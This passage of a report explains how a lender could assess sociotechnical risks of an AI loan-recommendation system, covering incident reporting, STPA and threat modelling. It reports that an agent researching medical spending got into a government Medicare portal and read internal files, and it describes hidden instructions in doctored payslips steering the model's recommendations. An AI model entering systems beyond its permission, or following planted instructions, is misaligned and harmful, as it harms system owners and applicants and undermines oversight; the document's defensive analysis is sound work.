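OWASP has drafted an alternative, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines a CVSS score with features of an agent such as its autonomy and access to tools. This would better distinguish a system that recommends loans from one that pays them out, but it would still capture little about the officer. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard report for AI flaws, including ones that aren't conventional security vulnerabilities, and a way to share such reports with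 everyone affected. That seems more promising for cases of manipulation because a report can describe the conditions of use that make an attack work, even if there is no product to patch.

### Reporting by harm

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, since its duty to report serious incidents depends on the harm. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

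- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, or sooner for deaths and the most disruptive cases. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. For credit scoring, these duties should take practical effect in December 2027, when the postponed high-risk rules start to apply.

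The definition fits manipulation better than most security definitions because it doesn't require a break-in. If manipulated refusals led to unlawful discrimination, the lender might have to report them. A single bad loan of 5,000 would probably not be serious enough to report. The Act requires providers already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, which may include many financial firms, to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

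The 15 days start when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the deadline does not speed up detection. The Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before changing the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A lender that rewrites the system's instructions to block an attack should therefore keep a copy of the old ones.

### The Medicare portal

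Reporting can be slow even when a company has detailed records of what its AI agent did. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

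| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 88 |
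| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which helps explain the first delay. OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell the agency. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours.

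The harm appears to have been small. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles describes the impact as "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

As far as these accounts show, no attacker had manipulated the agent, so the case illustrates slow reporting rather than manipulation. The lender is worse off in one respect, because OpenAI could search its own records and warn the victim, whereas the applicant who sent a doctored payslip may be the only person who knows about it.

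The delay also came close to 90 days, a common limit for keeping logs. If Services Australia had used that limit, it would have deleted the log entries for 19 June on 17 September. Its security team was still going through the logs on 18 September to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had done.

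## What steps would a sociotechnical risk assessment take?

A sociotechnical risk assessment would start with the people who could be harmed, work back to the decisions that would harm them, and test whether an attacker could cause those decisions. No single published method covers all of this. Safety engineers have methods for tracing harm to its causes, security specialists have methods for analyzing attackers, and some researchers have methods for learning from people both groups tend to overlook. The lender can combine these methods in ten steps, although nobody has yet tested the full combination.

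### 1. Write down the conditions of use

The lender begins by writing its operational design domain. Khlaaf proposes extending the use of these domains from self-driving cars to other AI systems, because a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to assess them all. She wants a separate assessment for each intended use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general.

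Her version has five categories, and organisations can add their own. The lender might fill them in like this:

| Category | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Personal loans of up to 5,000 for salaried applicants |
| Users and agents | Loan officers, applicants, the model's supplier, anyone named in a document |
| Vector (where an attack or failure could enter) | Upload page, extracted text, model, explanation on the officer's screen, appeals |
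| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability, language, migration status |
| Assets | Money, bank statements, officers' time |

Khlaaf also asks what each person in the process is there to do. Her list of roles includes correcting errors, slowing a process down, taking responsibility and being a "warm body". The lender has to decide which role its officers have. They need time and evidence to correct errors, and the lender shouldn't count them as protection against a doctored payslip if they are mainly there to take responsibility.

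The statement also makes clear that the assessment does not cover self-employed applicants or a marketing team that wants to offer credit cards to everyone the system recommends.

### 2. List the losses and who bears them

The next three steps come from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. As Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018), a loss can occur even if no component fails. In one case in Washington State, car ferries, rental cars and the cars' anti-theft devices all worked as designed, but together they brought the ferries to a standstill. A rental company had fitted the devices to disable a car if it moved with the engine off, as every car on a ferry does, so nobody could drive the rental cars off the ferries.

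The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent. In an aviation example from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, these include deaths among people near the aircraft as well as its passengers. The lender's list should also include people who never use its system:

- An applicant who could have repaid a loan doesn't get one.
- A borrower takes on a debt they can't repay.
- A victim of identity theft has to fight a debt in their name.
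- The lender loses its money.
- Strangers see an applicant's bank statements, which also name relatives and employers.
- An officer takes the blame for a decision they had no means of checking.

Much AI risk management begins with a hazard, usually something a model can do, and then works out how it might cause harm. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University recommends starting with the harm and working back to the hazards. It compares the usual approach to the response to Hurricane Katrina. The breached levee led to a new $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a lender that starts with prompt injection may build an excellent filter but still leave fraud victims with no way to contact the lender.

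Managers may not know about harms to other people. Julia Slupska, Scarlet Dawson Duckworth, Linda Ma and Gina Neff explored a remedy, participatory threat modelling, in a short 2021 paper. Threat modelling ordinarily involves specialists listing the likely adversaries and what each could do. In the participatory version, researchers hold workshops with people whom mainstream security research often overlooks. Participants describe what security means in their daily lives, name the threats they see, and discuss the protections they have and want, according to *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), which applies the method to young women living alone in China. Slupska also used the method with migrant domestic workers in a 2022 study.

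The lender could invite refused applicants, victims of identity theft, debt advisers and its own junior officers. They might well mention people who take out loans in a partner's name, using the partner's genuine documents. A security team that pictures attackers as strangers could easily miss this, and no test for forged payslips would detect it.

Workshops can't show how common a threat is. The researchers in China acknowledge that discussing threats can prime participants to see more of them. Few participants will know about hidden text, so the workshops add to the specialists' list rather than replace it. The lender should let an outside group, such as a debt charity, choose whom to invite. Otherwise it may hear only from its satisfied customers.

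### 3. Draw who controls what

The analysts then draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Each controller sends instructions to the level below and receives feedback from it. The diagram should include people and outside organisations. INCOSE's aviation example includes the regulator, manufacturers and airlines, as well as the crew and the autopilot.

The lender's diagram would include at least these relationships:

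- The regulator sets rules for the lender and receives its reports.
- Managers set the credit policy and the officers' targets, and see how many files each officer completes.
- Officers approve or decline loans. They see the recommendation and explanation, and the original documents if they open them.
- The supplier updates the model and learns about problems mainly from its customers.
- The second officer can reverse a refusal, but hears of it only if the applicant appeals.

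Missing feedback is often easy to spot in such a diagram. Managers eventually learn about bad loans through missed payments, but they learn about wrongful refusals only if applicants appeal, so the lender could make hundreds of them and still believe its system works well. The diagram has no line from victims of identity theft to the lender, because only applicants can appeal.

The diagram may also expose control that nobody intended. The lender meant applicants only to supply information, but an applicant can hide an instruction to the model in a payslip. The analysts should add that line of control to the diagram too.

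### 4. Find the harmful control actions

A control action is a decision or instruction that changes what happens next, such as approving a loan. For each one, the analysts consider whether it could cause a loss if someone took it, failed to take it, or took it at the wrong time. (The full method also covers actions that stop too soon or go on too long.) Here are some results for the lender:

| Control action | Harmful if taken | Harmful if not taken | Harmful if mistimed |
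|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves a loan | The salary is false or the identity stolen | The applicant could have repaid | The employer hasn't confirmed the salary yet |
| Officer calls the employer | The phone number came from a forged payslip | The salary is false | The money has already gone out |
| Supplier updates the model | The new version follows hidden instructions more often | A known weakness remains | The lender has just finished testing the old version |
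| Manager suspends the system's recommendations | Officers can't keep up and start to rush | An attack is under way | The bad loans have already gone through |

The source of the employer's phone number is easy to overlook. A call to check the payslip doesn't verify it if the officer dials a number that the forger printed on it.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does for advanced AI systems. If the hazard is that the lender pays out on an unconfirmed salary, the constraint is that the lender must not pay out until someone has confirmed the salary through a source the applicant didn't supply.

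In the last of the four parts of STPA outlined in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how a harmful action could happen. William Young and Nancy Leveson's security version, STPA-Sec, is the same up to this point and then adds deliberate causes to the accidental ones. An officer might approve a false salary because the model misread a blurred payslip, because the supplier had changed the model, or because the payslip contained a hidden instruction. The constraint protects the lender in all three cases. The lender's safety and security teams can also work from the same table, so neither can assume that the other is responsible for the payslip.

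*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* points out that STPA-Sec doesn't consider security problems that aren't also safety problems, such as a breach of confidentiality. The lender should therefore also trace each bank statement from upload to deletion and note who can read it at each stage.

People disagree about how much work this takes. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA takes far fewer resources than older methods of hazard analysis, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive and treats that as the main limit on wider use. Ten control actions with three kinds of fault each would give the lender 30 cells to fill, and each could need several scenarios.

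A language model could draft the table, but the lender would then depend on another AI system that might be wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to its own AI-assisted tool for this reason. An officer who knows the work should pay most attention to the cells the model left empty, because a missing hazard is harder to notice than an implausible one.

### 5. Ask who would gain, at what cost and through which channel

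After listing the harmful actions, the lender can consider who would want to cause them. This step combines threat modelling with Hardt and colleagues' model of gaming, in which people cheat if they would gain more than they would lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden instruction manipulates the model one time in five, and officers then approve 70% of the manipulated recommendations. For a loan of 5,000, each doctored application is worth an average of 700 to a fraudster (0.2 × 0.7 × 5,000), ignoring the risk of punishment. Anyone who can prepare one for less has a reason to try. If calls to employers expose nine in ten of the false salaries, the value drops to 70.

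The risk also depends on the channel an attacker uses. Anyone can use the upload page, so the lender should expect many clumsy attempts. Very few people can tamper with the supplier's updates, but anyone who did could affect every application.

It's less obvious who would gain from a wrongful refusal. A stranger rarely benefits when someone is refused a loan, but a former partner or a business rival might. They could file an obviously false application in the person's name so that the lender's fraud checks later flag the real one. Workshop participants can help because they may know of people who would do this and of documents those people could get.

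### 6. Ask what each person could know

In STPA, every controller acts on a picture of the situation, and a wrong picture can lead to a harmful decision even if the controller reasons well. Leveson and Thomas describe pilots who kept breaking the pedals in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip of an aircraft's nose as it comes to a stop, so the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Training or punishing them would not have fixed the lack of feedback that caused the problem.

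For each loss scenario, the lender can likewise ask what would look different to the decision-maker if the attack had happened. If nothing would, that person isn't a safeguard against it. This is a practical test of the "epistemic access" that Sterz and colleagues require for effective oversight.

If a file contains a hidden instruction, an officer who reads only the explanation fails this test, but one who sees the extracted text beside the original page may pass. If a fraud ring submits a batch of files, only someone who looks at the whole queue is likely to pass.

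Some people could recognise an attack immediately, but nobody asks them. For example, a victim of identity theft knows that they didn't apply for a loan. The lender could find this out by messaging the victim before it pays out the loan, using contact details that didn't come from the application.

### 7. Test the whole chain

The lender then tests how the model and the officers together handle manipulated files. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay calls testing in real operating conditions vital, because tests of a model alone don't capture how its surroundings produce harm.

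In a hypothetical test, the lender puts 200 doctored payslips into the normal queue, each with a false salary and a hidden instruction. The model recommends approving 40 of them, and the officers approve 28 of those 40. The model's error rate is 20% and the officers' is 70%, but the most important figure for the lender is 14%, the share of doctored files that led to a wrong decision someone acted on. With only 200 files, the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 20%.

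Officers should know that the queue contains test files, but not which ones. Someone outside the queue has to stop payments on the test files. Managers shouldn't discipline officers for the results, or officers will start declining anything unusual. For the same reason, the test should include genuine files that look slightly odd, to measure how many honest applicants the officers turn away. The person who writes the doctored files should have time to practise on a copy of the system, as a real fraudster might.

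Wrongful refusals need a different test, because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A second officer could reassess a random sample of refused applications without seeing the recommendation. The lender could also approve a few refused applicants at random and see who repays, though it would have to accept some losses.

Between tests, the lender can watch for signs that officers are relying on the system too much. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, suggests tracking how often people accept or override recommendations, and how many decisions go through without meaningful human review. He proposes the measure

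*A = 1 − N_auto / N_total*

where *N_auto* is the number of decisions without such a review and *N_total* is the number of all decisions. If officers decide 3,500 of the 10,000 monthly applications without opening a document, *A* is 0.65, well below the 0.80 that Basir uses as an example of a minimum.

The measure can show that officers have stopped looking, but not whether they are looking at the right things. An officer who carefully reads a manipulated explanation may be counted as having reviewed the file meaningfully, so the lender still needs the doctored files to test whether reviews catch anything.

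### 8. Rate severity and likelihood

Khlaaf's method rates each hazard by severity and frequency. Severity has four classes, from catastrophic (1) to minor (4). The "critical" class (2) includes consequential errors that affect many people, and the "major" class (3) includes errors that affect a few people or cause a moderate financial loss. Frequency runs from frequent (A) to improbable (E), so a major hazard that occurs occasionally scores 3C. Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate likelihood for AI.

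The lender can at least show its uncertainty by estimating a range. It doesn't know how many applicants hide instructions, but Zhang and colleagues' résumé counts provide rough bounds: per 10,000 résumés, 7 had hidden instructions and 100 had hidden text of any kind. If 7 to 100 of the lender's monthly applications are doctored and 10% to 20% of those succeed, it makes 0.7 to 20 bad loans a month, worth 3,500 to 100,000. Loan files may well differ from résumés, and doctored applications would quickly become more common if a successful trick spread online.

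That range is wide, but the lender can use it to decide what to investigate next. The number of attempts is uncertain by a factor of 14, and the success rate by only a factor of two. A month of scanning for hidden text, which costs very little, would therefore be more useful than another test of the officers.

To convert the range into a rating, suppose the lender defines its frequency levels as follows (again, invented):

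- A: more than ten cases a month
- B: one to ten a month
- C: fewer than one a month, but at least one a year
- D: less than one a year, but at least one in ten years
- E: less often than that

The rating for the hidden instruction is then 3A to 3C. Recording only the middle value, 3B, would make the estimate look far more certain than it is.

### 9. Choose measures of every kind

AI developers often try to reduce risk by changing the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay recommends also considering the data, the organisation's processes, staff training and the law, then choosing the combination that best reduces harm. Its main example is image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing intimate images without consent and using AI to fake them. Developers can remove such images from training data and test what their models produce. Other measures can't be achieved by changing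 a model. Payment companies can refuse to serve websites that sell the images, search engines can delist them, and US law now requires platforms to take them down when a victim reports them.

Technical measures for the lender include scanning for hidden text and showing officers the extracted text beside the original. The main procedural measure is to confirm salaries through an independent source. The supplier could agree in its contract to announce model changes in advance, keep records and help with investigations.

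The remaining measures would help people the lender has already harmed. Basir's framework includes a redress officer, who handles appeals and corrects contested decisions. The lender's officer should also help identity theft victims who never applied for a loan. The officer could stop debt collection as soon as a victim reports the theft, correct the victim's credit record and pay the victim's costs. By Anderson's rule, these measures would also give the lender a stronger reason to prevent fraud.

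A new safeguard can also cause harm, so the lender should add it to the table of control actions. If an officer calls an employer, the employer learns that an employee may be looking for a loan. For a domestic worker who lives in her employer's house, that might be worse than being refused the loan. The lender could let applicants choose another check, such as a salary record sent directly by a payroll company.

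Khlaaf recommends recalculating the risk after each set of measures. If salary checks stop nine in ten bad loans, the estimate falls to between 0.07 and 2 a month, or 3B to 3D. The top of that range may still be more than the lender will accept.

### 10. Name the changes that trigger a new assessment

An assessment goes out of date when the system or its use changes, so the lender should decide in advance which changes call for a new one. Some concern the operational design domain, such as a higher loan limit, a new group of applicants or another team that wants to use the recommendations. Others concern the technology, such as a new model version or permission to send email. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is that safeguards must always match a model's actual capabilities and autonomy, so an upgrade that makes a system more useful can make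 its old safeguards inadequate.

Gradual changes need numerical thresholds for action. Basir proposes thresholds that automatically trigger a response, such as more human review or a return to an earlier model. The lender might order a new assessment if *A* falls below 0.80 or if officers catch fewer than half of the test files. It should set these limits before it knows the results, because a manager with a long queue will be tempted to explain away a month of poor results.

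### The finished table

The table summarizes the ten steps for five harmful actions. Every entry applies only to the conditions of use that the lender wrote down at the start.

| Harmful action and cause | Who loses | What could reveal it in time | Rating | Measures | Reassess if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves a false salary because of a hidden instruction | The lender, any victim of identity theft | Extracted text beside the original, the employer's answer | 3A to 3C, or 3B to 3D with salary checks | Hidden-text scan, independent salary check, supplier's records, help for identity-theft victims | The model or loan limit changes |
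| An officer approves a loan that someone requested with a partner's genuine documents | The partner | A private message to the partner | Major, frequency unknown | Independent contact before payment, pause in debt collection | Debt advisers report similar cases |
| An officer declines a real applicant because a rival filed a false application in their name | The applicant | The applicant's own account | Major, frequency unknown | A call before any refusal for suspected fraud, correction of records | Successful appeals increase |
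| A manager approves a retrained model that a fraud ring has influenced by repaying small loans | The lender, honest applicants | Results of the old and new models on the same files | Critical, frequency unknown | Limit on linked accounts in the training data, right to return to the old model | The lender plans to retrain the model |
| A manager lets recommendations continue during an attack | The lender, identity-theft victims | The share of test files that officers catch | Critical, frequency unknown | Agreed threshold for suspension, extra officers on call | Officers miss more test files |

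The lender has an estimate of frequency for only one of the five actions. It would learn more by asking debt advisers how often they see loans taken out by partners than by making up numbers to rank the other four. It can act before it has the answer, because contacting people independently before paying or refusing would help with the first three actions, however common they are.

### What other schemes add

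The AI Security Map, a catalogue by Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) of the Japanese company KDDI Research, links technical weaknesses to effects on people. One part covers the information system and lists 13 ways in which a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability can do damage, plus six further problems with qualities such as fairness and explainability. The other part lists 36 effects on consumers, non-consumers, society and AI providers. The links can be direct, as when a leak violates someone's privacy, or can pass through several effects, as when disinformation leads to financial losses among people who have never used the AI system.

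The lender could use the map to check its list of losses. If it looked up indirect prompt injection, it would find a loss of control over the system's output, linked to unfair treatment and financial harm. It would also have to read entries that don't seem to cover its applicants. The map lists lost job and life opportunities under consumers, whom Kato and colleagues describe as users of AI, but a loan applicant can lose an opportunity without ever using the lender's system.

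Kato and colleagues conclude that integrity has the widest influence because its loss can affect all six of the other qualities, which fits the doctored payslip well. They also conclude that attackers tend to target confidentiality first, apparently because their map lists five kinds of damage under it, compared with four each for integrity and availability. The number of categories is weak evidence of how often attacks happen. For some harms, the map also includes a recommendation to keep a human in the loop, but no indication of how well this works.

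Help Net Security's *AI Security Map*, a news article about the research, suggests using the map to assess suppliers, plan for different scenarios and explain risks to a board. In the article, Kat Traxler of the security company Vectra AI advises companies to use commercial models, which would shift much of the responsibility for explainability and fairness to the providers. That may be sensible for the model itself, but the lender already rents its model, and the supplier can't check a salary or answer a fraud victim's letter.

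Basir's Social Responsibility Stack has six layers, which run from turning values into measurable limits to monitoring and governing the system. Most usefully, it distinguishes three kinds of risk that need different safeguards. Adversarial risks come from deliberate manipulation, structural risks from biased data or unequal institutions, and emergent risks from feedback and adaptation. For example, refusals among migrants could rise because of an attack, training data with too few foreign payslips, or applicants copying advice that no longer works, but tighter security would help only against the attack.

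Some of Basir's safeguards work better against accidents than against attackers. In his loan example, the system sends uncertain cases to a person, but a hidden instruction could get around this by making the model report high confidence. His framework is also a proposal with examples, and he leaves evaluating it in real deployments to future work.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay also covers who should do the assessment. It recommends that deployers assess their own uses of AI, but not alone. Drawing on the regulatory scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, it considers four qualities in an assessor: independence, representativeness, expertise and capacity. The lender has the capacity, because it controls the queue and can insert test files. It is less independent, since finding wrongful refusals would cost it money, and it doesn't represent the people it refuses. A debt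 charity is more independent and represents those people better, but it can't run the test by itself. The lender could run the test, with the charity helping to choose the losses and the pass mark, and an outside auditor checking the results before the lender's managers see them.

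## Do such assessments find more than technical testing does?

Sociotechnical assessments probably find some hazards that a component-by-component analysis misses, but the evidence is modest and comes mainly from studies of cars, trains and aircraft. Most of it compares STPA with older ways of analysing a design on paper. None of the comparisons includes a technical security test of an AI system or shows that finding more hazards led to fewer harms.

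### Comparisons on the same system

The best-controlled comparison, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), was a small study of 21 students trained in STPA and two older methods. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and traces the combinations of events that could cause it. Each of three groups of seven students used all three methods, applying each to a different system: a train door, an anti-lock brake and a collision warning system for aircraft. The researchers counted the safety requirements that the groups wrote.

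| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", but there was no list of the real hazards to check against. The three shares add up to 100%, so they only show how the students' combined output divides among the methods. STPA also took longer, and its lead over FMEA shrinks from 36% to about 10% when measured per minute of work. Each average comes from only three group reports.

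The results were closer when researchers analysed a single system themselves. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found 21 hazards in a car's collision-avoidance system with FMEA, while an earlier STPA of the same system had found 22. Of the 30 distinct hazards on the two lists, STPA missed eight and FMEA missed at least nine, which is a good reason to use both methods. STPA described the causes in more detail, but neither analysis identified a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because drivers have little to do in that system. The study is therefore a poor guide to how loan officers work with AI.

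*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each of a system's functions fails.

The most realistic trial comes from aviation. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project in which about 20 experts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and others from NASA and international regulators, applied STPA to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They then compared the STPA results and the original assessments with problems that had emerged in service, which neither the STPA teams nor the original assessors had known about. According to the participants, STPA revealed real flaws that the original assessors had overlooked.

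Checking against later problems is a much better test than counting entries in a table. But the project's conclusions come from surveys of the participants. For example, most of them believed STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's automation problems more reliably than current practice, but hindsight makes that easier to believe. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

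The closest thing to a count of harms avoided comes from a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Google judged that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The company made this estimate itself, in hindsight, and it concerns the reliability of a service, not attacks on it.

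### Applications to machine learning

Studies of machine learning show that these methods can find social hazards, but they don't show how many the methods miss. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the development and use of image generators and found functional, social and ethical problems, many of which arose between models, users and development teams. FMEA contributed to these findings as well as STPA, so an organisation may gain as much from widening what it examines as from changing its method.

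Mylius applied STPA to a published safety plan for an AI agent and found causes of failure that the plan had not made explicit, though the plan was never meant to be exhaustive.

Ordinary STPA can also miss hazards specific to machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares it with an extended version, DeepSTPA, which also covers how developers build a model and what its parts do. Ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, but DeepSTPA was more complex and took longer. DeepSTPA's developers made the comparison, so its advantage needs independent confirmation. Still, the lender could easily draw a control diagram that begins at the upload page and leaves out the data its supplier used for training.

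### Who is in the room

One well-founded objection is that the results depend on who takes part. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave people detailed instructions for attacking a language model, including which rule to break and which demographic group to target. They also matched testers and raters to those groups, and when raters disagreed, another person considered both sides' reasons. People rating content about their own group were more likely to judge that the model had broken the rules on hate speech and stereotypes.

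The experiment shows that a tester's background can change what they count as a failure. It doesn't show that the extra failures would have led to harm, or that a more varied group would find more security weaknesses. For the lender, testers' experience of debt or identity theft may matter more than their demographic background.

Technical tests depend on people too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and sometimes inconsistent. Automation helps, but the review also includes evidence that human oversight remains indispensable. It adds that an attack success rate can change from one session to the next. People also have to choose the prompts, since the review says that testers of a banking chatbot need prompts about banking.

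The lender can measure part of the problem by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it found half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total:

*N ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30*

The teams have found 25 distinct hazards, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will notice the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The lender should therefore treat five as a minimum. It should also treat a small overlap as a sign that it has stopped looking too early.

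### Where does it end, and who fixes what?

A sociotechnical assessment has no natural end. The lender could start with payslips and go on to its officers' pay, the local job market and the regulation of employers. Mylius responds to a similar complaint, that STPA is too heavy a process, by suggesting that analysts start with the losses that matter most and examine only the harmful actions that could lead to them. They still need a fairly complete control diagram, but they don't have to write scenarios for every box.

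This limits the work, but someone must decide which losses matter most, and the lender would naturally put its own money first. Before it begins, it could instead agree with outsiders on a few losses and a stopping rule, such as ending after two workshops in a row have added no serious hazard. A technical checklist has a clearer end only because its writers have already decided what to leave out.

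Critics can also object that a broad assessment blurs responsibility. If incentives, training, the model and the credit policy all contributed to a bad loan, each department can blame another. STPA partly avoids this by naming who takes each harmful action. Mylius stresses that analysts can trace each scenario to a particular hazard and loss, so it is clear why someone has to act.

Naming an owner for a problem doesn't give that person the power to fix it. The lender's analysts may correctly conclude that the supplier should announce changes to its model, but the lender is a small customer and can't force it to, so the lender needs a measure it controls, such as testing the model every week. The objection is strongest against assessments that end with a list of "contributing factors" and no named owner, deadline or budget.

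### What would it cost?

If "part-time" means half-time, Google's pilot took five person-months. At an invented rate of 6,000 per person-month, the same effort would cost the lender 30,000. On the earlier invented estimates, bad loans from hidden instructions cost the lender between 3,500 and 100,000 a month, and salary checks would prevent nine-tenths of those losses. The assessment would then pay for itself in about ten days at the top of the range, or in nearly ten months at the bottom, before counting the cost of the checks.

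But the lender could start calling employers tomorrow without any assessment. It would be paying for the assessment to find hazards it would otherwise have missed, and it can't know in advance how much finding them is worth. This makes the objection about cost harder to answer than supporters of STPA tend to admit.

They also disagree about how much expertise a team needs. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough for a pilot within a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt say a project should include an expert facilitator, a role that typically takes years of experience. MIT PSAS's *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (2026) gives some support to the more demanding view. It describes an audit of a government-funded project in which a highly educated and experienced team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without getting the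 expected results.

Most small deployers can't afford a team like that. Mylius suggests that AI companies share analyses and reusable components, and lenders could do the same through a trade association. Many lenders have an upload page, a rented model, a loan officer and an appeals process. A shared analysis would cover these common parts, and each lender would check its own permissions, staffing and customers.

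### Can a regulator check the result?

Regulators may currently struggle to review an STPA-based assessment. Thomas and Van Houdt report that even the FAA, which has been interested in STPA for years, has no guidance for companies submitting such an assessment and no criteria specific enough for reviewing one.

Standards are starting to fill this gap. The auditors in the MIT PSAS case used SAE J3307, a 2025 engineering standard that sets out the steps of an STPA and what each should produce. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) presents another, AIR6913, for using STPA alongside the usual assessment of civil aircraft. An auditor can use such standards to check that the lender drew a control diagram and considered every control action, but still can't tell from the paperwork whether the analysts overlooked borrowers' partners.

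A regulator could learn more by sending lenders its own doctored applications. It would also need to avoid punishing companies for disclosing problems. Participants in the aviation trial warned that companies have little reason to share new safety concerns with regulators, because doing so may delay approval. A lender that looks hard for wrongful refusals has a similar problem, because its report could be used as evidence against it.

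### Assessment by fixed rules

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, offer a very different solution. They want assessors who have the same evidence to reach the same result, which they see as essential for audits. Their method works like this:

1. An assessor examines specified engineering records, such as software lists, build logs and deployment settings.
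2. Using a written scoring guide, the assessor gives each security control a score from 0 to 3, where 3 is strongest.
3. A fixed mapping connects these controls to the defences listed in MITRE's ATLAS.
4. Fixed rules calculate how feasible each attack technique is, again from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker.
5. The program reports this with a separate impact level and a trail back to the evidence.

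If *s* and *s′* are two sets of control scores and *Fₜ* is the feasibility of technique *t*, the rules guarantee that

*s′ ≥ s implies Fₜ(s′) ≤ Fₜ(s)*

Huang and colleagues formally verified two properties that few human assessors could guarantee: strengthening controls never makes an attack look easier, and every permitted set of scores produces a valid result.

The researchers tested the framework on five open-source AI projects by raising the scores of selected controls to the maximum and recalculating the risks. An index that combines feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, which is software for running models, and from 324 to 266 for the Cassava Example project. The worst individual risks didn't change, because other necessary controls were still missing. In another test, they added real security checks to copies of projects.

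These reductions show that the calculator responds sensibly to better controls, but not that attackers would succeed less often, because the index is calculated from the controls themselves and nobody attacked the projects. The scoring guide, the mapping and the assessor's scores also depend on human judgement, but other people can inspect those choices and repeat the calculation.

Huang and colleagues explicitly leave out how often attacks occur, what attackers gain and how they adapt. The framework also takes its evidence from engineering records. If the lender's officers stopped opening documents and their success at catching doctored files fell from 90% to 30%, the framework would still give the same result, because the software lists and build logs would not have changed.

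The framework allows new controls, so the lender could add one for how well officers catch doctored files. It might score 0 if nobody tests the officers, 1 if they catch less than half of the files, 2 if they catch at least half, and 3 if they catch at least 90%. A regulator could then repeat that part of the assessment as easily as the rest. But someone would first have to recognise that officers' behaviour matters and run the test.

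### An adapted threat model

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) leaves more room for human judgement. It adapts STRIDE, a widely used checklist of six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For AI, "tampering" includes poisoning a model's training data, and "elevation of privilege" includes getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Analysts map the flow of data, identify threats at each boundary, and score each threat by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

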